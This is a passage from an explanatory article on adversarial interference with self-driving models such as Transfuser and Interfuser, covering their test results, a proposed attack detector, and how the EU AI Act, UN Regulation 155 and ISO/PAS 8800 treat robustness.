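| Strong interference, every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Strong interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Both models drove very badly under continuous blur. Transfuser hit other road users or objects 11 times and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Blurring fewer than two frames per second still coincided with two collisions, so these models do not tolerate isolated bad frames the way a tracker does.

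The other results are too erratic to rank the attacks. Ghost objects did far more damage to Transfuser when they appeared in every fourth frame than in every frame. Interfuser drove better under some interference than under none, because it was so cautious in the undisturbed run that it ran out of time. Each score seems to come from a single drive on one route, where one collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points and small changes early on alter all the traffic that follows. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, a set of constraints applied to the network's output. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

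They propose a small network that recognises attacked frames, so that the car could switch to a safe mode. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the test used the same three attacks it had been trained on. They also acknowledge assuming that the attacker does not know about the network.

### Do manufacturers use adversarial training?

There appears to be no public evidence that any manufacturer uses adversarial training in the perception system of a production car. Some may do so, but companies rarely publish how they train these networks. Failed attacks cannot show whether they do, because a printed adversarial sign may fail even if the manufacturer has not hardened the network. The network may differ from the substitute the attacker used to design the sign, or the car may have stored a correct reading of the sign from a single second.

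### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit of the rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples. The article specifies no attack, perturbation budget or minimum score. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards and benchmarks that should add the missing detail.

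Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to cars only indirectly. Vehicles need type approval, in which an authority checks a model before the manufacturer may sell it, and the Act leaves the regulation of such products mostly to type-approval law. Under the current wording of *Article 2*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, only a few of the Act's articles apply to these products, and Article 15 is not one of them. The start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products therefore does not by itself impose Article 15 on carmakers.

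The European Commission's *Article 109* page shows a paragraph added to the EU's vehicle safety regulation. It requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts detailed rules under that provision for AI systems that serve as safety components. Those rules could include a concrete robustness test for cars, but the obligation to consider Article 15 does not create one.

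UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity applies to new cars in the EU. It requires manufacturers to run an audited system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test whether their countermeasures work. An altered road sign can be one of those risks, but the regulation leaves the choice of test to the manufacturer and the approval authority and sets no minimum robust accuracy for a network.

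ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by errors in its AI components, which is closer to what matters on the road than AP50 is. Developers derive their own safety requirements and assemble evidence that the system meets them. The specification does not prescribe a standard adversarial attack or a common pass mark.

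A manufacturer can therefore choose both the attack and the score it considers good enough. RobustDet's designers were equally free to choose, and the attack they used was too weak to show that the detector was unprotected. An approval authority can ask for better evidence, but none of these texts specifies which attacks it should require or how many missed stops it should accept.
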